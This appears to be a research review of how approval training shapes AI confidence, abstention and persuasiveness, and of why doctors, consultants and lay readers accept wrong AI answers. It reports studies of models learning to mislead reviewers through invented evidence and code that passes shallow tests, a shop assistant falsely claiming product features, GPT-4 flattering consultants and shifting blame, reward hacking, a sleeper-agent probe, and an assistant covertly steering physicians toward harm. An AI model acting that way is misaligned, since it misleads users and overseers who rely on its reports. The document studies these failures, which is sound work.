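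The crowdworkers missed factual errors throughout, and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers' own check found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and contained fewer claims. Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. The correlation alone can't show that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured, but the errors that crowdworkers missed point to a real bias.

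Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a public reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with a phrase like "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the model's training data, human raters also favored texts without hedges, but much more weakly. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common among the rejected texts.

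Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time, far more often than the human data support. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the researchers scored short fragments unlike the answers the reward model was trained on. Still, it is an example of a mild human preference becoming a strong learned one before reinforcement learning starts.

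Because plain statements score best, a model trained under this pressure can score well by leaving out "I think", without adding emphatic claims of certainty. Readers in the same study judged plain statements to be about as reliable as emphatic ones, so the omission has consequences, which a later section discusses. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before RLHF and fewer afterwards.

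Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their certainty from 0 to 10 after answering. The ratings were spread out before RLHF and bunched near the top after it. To find out why, the researchers attached random ratings to existing answers and gave them to reward models. The reward models consistently scored an answer higher with a rating of 7 to 10 attached than with a rating of 0 to 3, even when human raters had rejected the answer.

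A penalty for doubt would reconcile this result with the finding that expressions of certainty earn no bonus. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence ratings with low ones, and a stated confidence of 2 out of 10 is itself a hedge.

### Rewarding well-placed confidence

Leng and colleagues then tried two repairs. In one, they trained the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers that raters had rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning:

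r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer with the confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average with a stated confidence of 90% gains 0.8. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 at the same confidence, but would have gained 0.8 at 10%.

Both methods improved calibration and roughly matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of ordinary RLHF. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model cut the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

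However, both methods train the model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly, without checking whether the answer is correct. In arithmetic, high-scoring answers are mostly correct. In the earlier example of the faulty machines, many raters would approve the wrong time limit, so a reward calibrated in this way would encourage the model to state that limit with high confidence.

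### Abstention in current models

The most useful public measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without search or other tools. The instructions, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), ask the model to say when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above 0.5. The model is not given this threshold.

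The test also includes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The table gives some results from then and from later leaderboards, with the shares of wrong and unanswered questions calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
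|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of questions on which models scored about two points lower on average than on the original. About 13% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5 a year earlier. This large gain in reliability seems to come from knowing more rather than declining to answer more often. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each left 9% of questions without a definite answer, and when Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

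A model can know many facts and still guess when it should abstain. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the previous model in the line, ranked first for factual recall and 15th for avoiding hallucination. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed instructions to assert claims it had the information to recognise as false.

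Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have hallucination rates of 4%. The lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, was 17%. So developers can train models to abstain, though a low rate proves little by itself. A model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on another Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, and a model that refused every question would score zero.

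Argon's caution appears to substantially reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the revised test in October, no model it had measured, including Argon, had a net score above 48. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon can therefore have answered at most about half the questions correctly. Under the test's own rule, Fable 5.2 is clearly better, at 67. If each error subtracted 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while Argon would score about +32 with half the questions right, and about +5 with only 30% right. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if its instructions stated such a penalty. But a user who needs 90% confidence could reasonably choose Argon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

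Scoring has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. The company's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination, and its separate Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. But if the main index applies the published definition of hallucination rate directly, an extra correct answer can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and leaves 9 unanswered. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises by a point, which adds 0.10 to the index, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, which subtracts 0.14. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

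### How much approval training adds

A model released after pretraining and imitation alone, without approval training, would still fabricate rare facts, because its training text would still lack them. It would mostly state them flatly, as reference works do. Judging by the older GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, it would probably hedge more than a model with approval training, but not necessarily when its answers were wrong. It might also repeat more conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, which Kalai and colleagues list among the errors that RLHF has reduced.

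Approval training contributes to the problem mainly by removing expressions of doubt and inflating stated confidence. The cleanest evidence comes from Leng and colleagues, who compared the same models with and without standard RLHF and found that it generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Those models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how large the effect is in a 2026 frontier model. The gap between 4% and 57% in current hallucination rates suggests that whether a developer rewards abstention now matters more than whether it trains on people's preferences at all, since all of these companies probably use such preferences somewhere.

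It is easiest to reward a model for not answering when an answer key exists. A developer can look up Kalai's birthday and deduct nine points if the model gets it wrong. But there is no answer key for how much doubt to express in a statement like "it is probably too late to sue", and the raters in these experiments tended to give lower scores to answers with words like "probably".

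## Whether approval training makes errors harder for people to catch

A model that flatters its users and sounds certain can still make mistakes that a careful reviewer would notice. Wen and colleagues tested whether approval training also makes mistakes harder to notice. They found that the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a human reviewer judges correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points (papers usually call this the false positive rate). Other researchers have since found serious problems in how the team trained its models. The dispute helps to identify when approval training rewards persuasion instead of accuracy.

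### Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 45 people to review these arguments and dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, especially those who agreed with whatever the model wrote. The 35 who remained were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each reviewer saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reviewers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to review each program and could run their own tests.

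Reviewers judged outputs from before and after approval training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate |
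|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three set-ups, reviewers approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The false acceptance rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder mix of questions can't explain why it rose. Laziness can't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

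### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one example, the trained model had to defend the wrong claim that a shift to open-access journals would bring publishers more money. It invented figures for what open access would add to the British and Australian economies. The figures were not about publishers, but the reviewer agreed and cited them as the reason.

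Training also made the arguments more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning became subtler.

In programming, the model's wrong programs from before approval training typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. For one problem, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full test set and the one from after training passed only 26.8%, yet the worse program passed every test the reviewer tried. The trained model's code was also more tangled, with fewer helper functions. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, and the training had rewarded passing simple tests.

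Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work at Anthropic, a probe had identified flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. That probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. A more elaborate version did little better than chance on the approval-trained model. This may be because a planted trigger leaves a distinctive internal trace, while gradually learning a more convincing style does not. Success at detecting planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect ordinary mistakes.

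As a control, the team also rewarded the model for being correct instead of for looking correct. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose far less than under the original rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and reviewers often marked themselves unsure. Since the control also used reinforcement learning, this suggests that the flawed reward caused the persuasion.

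### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the story. It scored each argument using only the question and the two options, so it could not check whether quotations were accurate or whether the answer was correct.

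The model in training was hardly better off, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that in 86 to 88% of cases they no longer contained enough to answer the question. When the team reran the original training, their models learned to give a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model with so little of the story can do little to earn more reward except argue better.

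They then fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell.

The original team replied that the reward model's inability to check the passage was part of the design. It argued that human raters with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole story. It added that popular reinforcement-learning software commonly cuts long inputs. The point about hurried raters has some merit, since reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary pace and the reviewers had three. But even a hurried rater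 can search the passage for a quoted sentence, and the reward model could not. The paper also presents its pipeline as standard. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the story, but the text does not discuss the omission or the shortening.

Chandna and colleagues' challenge also has gaps. They changed the model, the prompts and the amount of text together. When they shortened the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the original drop in accuracy may be partly due to the older model or the original prompts. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It excludes a model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more persuasive, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

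A larger gap is that nobody showed the repaired model's answers to people. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers may have become more convincing. Even if they did, reviewers might still accept fewer wrong answers overall. In the original experiment, with accuracy near 50%, reviewers would have accepted roughly 22 wrong answers per hundred questions before training and 35 after it. If the repaired model's errors were as persuasive as the original trained model's, reviewers would accept about 20. This estimate combines figures from two different models, so it only illustrates how better accuracy can outweigh errors being harder to catch.

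The programming result is probably more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most prompts were complete, and rewarding the model for passing two simple tests gives it a fairly direct incentive to write programs that pass simple tests. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task. They don't dispute the general risk, and they accept that training on users' ratings has led deployed products to mislead people. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training on paid raters' judgments does the same.

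### When persuasion pays better than accuracy

A little algebra helps to show what the missing story changed. The share of answers that a grader approves is

approval = q · a + (1 − q) · w

where q is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the grader approves, and w is the false acceptance rate. Suppose that a model is right half the time, and that the grader approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. If training makes ten more answers in a hundred right, approval rises by 4 points, because a − w is 0.4. If training instead makes wrong answers more convincing and lifts w from 40% to 50%, approval rises by 5 points. Even a fairly good grader can reward persuasion slightly more than accuracy.

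If the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a equals w, and greater accuracy doesn't increase approval. q stays fixed if the model can't find the right answer, so training can change only a and w. The original reading task nearly met both conditions, which left the model little to learn except how to persuade.

In the same example, a model that is right 90% of the time gains less from persuasion, because raising w by ten points adds only 1 point of approval. But that figure is an average over all questions. As an earlier section explained, training acts on each prompt separately. When the model can't answer a question, q is near zero and almost all the available reward comes from being convincing.

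The grader's ignorance seems to matter more than the model's. The control that rewarded true correctness improved accuracy, presumably with the same shortened stories. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence, from a simulated shop in which what the model knew was varied. A customer who could see only prices wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear.

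Training for customers' immediate satisfaction made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much more likely to claim that the feature was present. The rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model's information left the matter open, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it showed that the feature was absent. Liang and colleagues also checked the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, and concluded that its statements had come to depend less on the truth, though it hadn't become much more confused about what was true. A shop is a simple setting, and a language model classified the assistant's claims, but the result suggests that an uninformed rater can be enough to produce the problem, which is somewhat worse when the model lacks information too.

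If the rater's ignorance is the cause, informing the rater should help. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment in the same kind of shop. When customers rated the assistant immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. When they first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as finding that the television had no 8K screen, the real value rose and the assistant learned to say what a product lacked. The simulation can show these outcomes because the features of every product are on file, but simulating the outcome of a limitation question would require knowing how the court would rule.

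### How far law, medicine and policy meet the condition

In law, a model with search can often get the answer right, because statutes and many judgments are public. The rater is less able to tell whether the answer is right. In the example of the faulty machines, a quick look at the cited section seems to confirm the wrong answer. For that part of the work, the gap between a and w is likely to be small.

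Other facts are missing for both the model and the rater. The answer to the faulty-machines question depends partly on what the warranty promised, and neither of them has the warranty. This is much like a question about a story that the training code has cut off. The right response is to ask for the missing text, but the reading experiment didn't allow this, because the model had to choose A or B and argue for it. Real assistants can ask, but whether they do will depend on whether raters or rubrics reward a request for more information over a firm answer.

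In medicine, too, a rater can look up the recommended dose of a common drug, but a question about one patient's chest pain may depend on an examination or blood test that nobody has described in the conversation. A doctor rating the answer can recognise that this information is missing, but a lay rater may not.

Policy and strategy most resemble the original reading task. A rater can check a memo's figures and citations, and perhaps its internal logic, but has almost no way to check the recommendation. If the formula is a fair guide, the pressure towards persuasion should be strongest in these two fields.

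All this is inferred from experiments with stories, programs and shop products. None of them measured how well lawyers or doctors detect a model's errors before and after approval training. Expert reviewers would probably start with a lower false acceptance rate, but the students in the programming task were also experienced in their subject, and their rate rose by 18 percentage points.

### Reviewers with an AI adviser

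The evidence is better on how non-experts judge legal and medical answers with AI help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 lay people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an older GPT model and could revise their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

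Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the model's help they reached 71%, but copying its initial answers would have given them 75%, so their checking slightly lowered their accuracy overall. The published figures imply that participants ended up with the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model's initial answer was right, and in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where it was wrong. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to the correct answer by itself. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together what it told them, or both.

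Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a very similar result for claims about COVID-19. A single GPT-4o adviser argued for a position that was right about half the time. People ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. In the 140 sessions where the adviser was wrong and the person had started out right, the adviser changed the person's mind about half the time.

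Online research didn't reliably help people catch errors. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants look up the claims in GPT-4's long answers. Participants became more confident in those answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. One group also received step-by-step research guidance from GPT-4, in effect a form of self-critique, but had no overall advantage.

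### Debate as an aid

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human rater decides between them. The hope is that exposing an error is easier than defending one. In the faulty machines example, a model that had to argue against the six-year answer would have a strong incentive to cite the statute on sales of goods. The rater would then only have to compare two statutes, which is much easier than discovering that a second one exists.

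Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). Among people who began with mainstream views about COVID-19, people switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. The debaters could cite reference sources, so some of the benefit may depend on the evidence available to them.

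*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it close to 50%. The improvement is statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, only about 92 people were in the debate condition, and for a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The researchers also wrote the competing statements without having experts check them.

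Combining several people's judgments after they had read a debate worked better. Voting weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion among the judges added nothing beyond the debate itself. This fits the earlier point about majority votes, since the typical rater was right slightly less than half the time before the debate and more than half the time after it. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of the total. A developer could train on only those judgments, but discarding the rest would be expensive.

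Showing people an argument for each answer may not be enough. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, some participants read such arguments before they questioned the model. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, and the probabilities they gave were less well calibrated. When a model that is right three times out of four has to argue both sides, it will often argue against the truth, and some readers will believe it.

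Debate also depends on one of the two answers being right. A good opponent can cite a statute on the limitation period. But if the question is whether the owner should sue a supplier the business still needs, two strong models would probably each make a strong case, and the rater would have to choose the more persuasive one.

### When the reviewer is also a model

It is less clear whether these aids also work for model graders. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels made up of copies of one model tended to conform. Outnumbered judges gave in to the majority more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong, and requiring a consensus made panels less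 accurate. Panels of different models did better, but the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

Model graders can also be misled by the same surface qualities as human raters. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked frontier models to compare pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They favoured specific detail, openly described procedures and conventional methods even when those features contained the flaw. Similarly, a legal answer can cite a real section number but apply the wrong statute. The test probably overstates how well the models would do in practice, because real proposals have several weaknesses at once and no clean version for comparison.

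Debate may be more useful during training than as an aid to a single decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge model decides. RLAIF is approval training with an AI model instead of a human rater. Carro and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that adding debate to RLAIF reduces reward hacking. They also cite an experiment in mathematical reasoning in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

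## Why professionals and lay users accept wrong answers

Raters in an experiment know they are there to find mistakes, but someone who consults a finished model usually wants to get on with something else and decides whether to believe the answer largely from how it reads. Experiments with patients, doctors and consultants show that this often leads to mistakes, and that expertise offers only partial protection.

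### Fluency, detail and sources as signs of quality

Nobody can check everything they read, so people judge unfamiliar text by features that tend to accompany good work, such as clear sentences, specific figures, orderly structure and references. These features used to be a useful guide because they took effort to produce. Someone who could explain a statute clearly had usually spent time studying the law. A language model can write an equally clear explanation in seconds, even if it has picked the wrong statute.

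Polish is weaker evidence that a legal letter is sound when a model polishes almost every letter it writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all legal letters are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are polished. By Bayes' rule, a polished letter is then sound 80% of the time. If half of a model's letters are also sound, but it polishes 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones, its polished letters are sound only 51% of the time.

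*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay readers judge medical advice. GPT-3 answered 150 patient questions taken from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer them. Four physicians graded the model's answers, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. Ninety-six lay readers each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

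| Readers' ratings | Doctors' answers | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' answers, but those are a weak benchmark. Some were clumsily written, and other physicians who didn't know the source rated the doctors' answers no more accurate than the model's. Comparing the model's good and bad answers is more informative. Given the original mix of answers, one that a reader judged valid would be accurate about 58% of the time, compared with 56% for an answer picked at random.

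The low-accuracy group included some answers that three physicians had marked "maybe" and none had marked wrong, so readers weren't always accepting a clear error. They were also imagining themselves as patients. Length can't explain the ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Readers found the model's answers easier to understand, which fits the idea that they were responding to fluency.

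Simply lengthening a model's explanations made people more confident in its answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The study asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. In one experiment, explanations ranged from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to a paragraph of roughly 60 to 120 words. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who had read long explanations would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 57% with the bare statements. Guessing would give 50%.

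The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75 to 78% of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59 to 60% of the time. Readers' confidence fell considerably when an explanation said "I am not sure." This makes the missing hedges described earlier more harmful, because a model that leaves out "I am not sure" gains nearly as much trust as one that claims certainty.

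Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and reduced it by about 21% when the tool was wrong. If these are percentage points, explanations help lay users overall only when the tool is right more than about 62% of the time. Many current tools would exceed that threshold on common conditions, but explanations could still leave a user with a rare condition worse off.

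### Automation bias among experts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence or judgment. Aviation researchers described it long before chatbots existed. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by accepting a diagnosis that the blood test contradicts, and an error of omission by not ordering a test because the system didn't suggest one. In the example of the faulty machines, a lawyer who never looks for a second statute because the answer cites only one makes an error of omission.

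Researchers measure the bias by planting errors in AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In a second experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with systematically biased AI predictions.

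The most relevant trial for language models is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. In this trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The recommendation was ALS, a different and usually fatal disease, and it cited an electrical muscle test whose results the physicians had never been given.

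| Readers and task | Accuracy with correct advice or none | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians, acute respiratory failure | 73.0% | 61.7% |
| Physicians with AI training, six written cases | 84.9% | 73.3% (half the advice wrong) |

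The last row understates how much each error lowered scores because it averages three flawed cases with three sound ones. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the sound cases, scores on the flawed ones fell by about 23 points. About 30% of the participants never consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the errors.

The radiologists followed a category number that came without any explanation, so automation bias does not require fluent prose. It is less clear whether fluent prose makes the bias worse in experts. Physicians in the skin study stayed about as accurate when the tool gave a convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis, while medical students deferred more. Xu suggests that experienced doctors can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. But the physicians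 also deferred more when they saw the tool's suggestion before forming a view. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, which may help explain why even the most experienced did so badly.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 225 physicians in which an assistant secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful choices raised the rate of such choices from 2% to 49%. Experience did not clearly protect them.

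Errors planted in a simulation are more frequent than errors in ordinary use, and the participants have no patient to worry about. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of deference in real consultations by comparing the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's assistance with the notes of those who did not. The two sets were nearly indistinguishable, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. This is weaker evidence about how doctors react to a wrong assessment, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed.

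### Checking is hardest where people most need help

People tend to consult a model about things they don't know. A business owner is more likely to ask about the four-year limit for suing over a sale of goods than a commercial lawyer who remembers it, and is much less likely to notice a wrong answer. A model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how often its users are misled, since they tend to ask about subjects they know too little about to spot an error.

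Checking also gets slower as the answer gets more useful. Ashoo divides checking into three steps: confirming that the cited source exists and contains the claim, that the model has interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows for this patient. The first step takes a minute, but the third may require a doctor to reconstruct the whole argument, in which case the model has saved very little work. The wrong answer about the faulty machines passes the first step, and a busy reader could easily stop there.

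*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently. Time pressure probably adds to the problem. The physicians in Qazi's trial had more than twelve minutes per case. An editorial published with Jabbour's study warned that the usual pressures of clinical work would compound such errors, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported.

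*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. The paper disputes the hope that a person and a model working together will catch each other's mistakes.

Users can accept a wrong answer because their own question led the model to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor misjudges 20 cases in 100 and the model errs in 10% of cases, independently of the doctor. Both would then be wrong in only two cases. But the doctor writes the prompt, and a doctor who suspects a muscle strain is likely to describe the symptoms that fit a strain. If that framing misleads the model in half of the misjudged cases, both are wrong in ten. The doctor also becomes more confident, because the model's answer seems like a second opinion.

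Patients can steer a model in the same way. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) reports that models were less accurate at diagnosing simulated patients who stated a preferred diagnosis or emphasised the symptoms that supported it. Sycophancy would make this worse, but even a model with no tendency to agree can be misled, because it can only reason from the symptoms the patient reports.

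### What happens when users push back

When companies promise to keep a human in the loop, they often count on users to question the model if they have doubts. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Walsh, describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of what happens when users do so. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

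When consultants asked for justification, the model first added statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. If they kept pushing, it apologised, praised them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, arguments and friendly "we" language. Sometimes it shifted the blame to the consultant, as in one reply that read, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data".

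Logs of the model's replies can't establish what the consultants would have decided if the replies had been neutral. Separate evidence shows that AI assistance can worsen results on this kind of work. In an experiment run with BCG, consultants who used AI on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the correct solution than those who worked alone, Legal Dive reported.

Randazzo's results are compatible with sycophancy, even though sycophancy often makes a model abandon a correct answer when a user objects. GPT-4 flattered the consultants while defending its recommendation, and both habits can please someone who wants a confident adviser. Because a model may abandon a correct answer or defend a wrong one, its reaction to "are you sure?" is poor evidence of whether the answer is right. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well respond differently.

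### Warnings, training and displayed uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to tell readers that a machine wrote the text, but labels of this kind had little effect overall when Shekar and colleagues tested them on another 100 people. Participants were told at the start that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. They trusted accurate model answers more when these were attributed to a doctor, but for the inaccurate answers, where a warning is needed, the labels made no detectable difference to trust.

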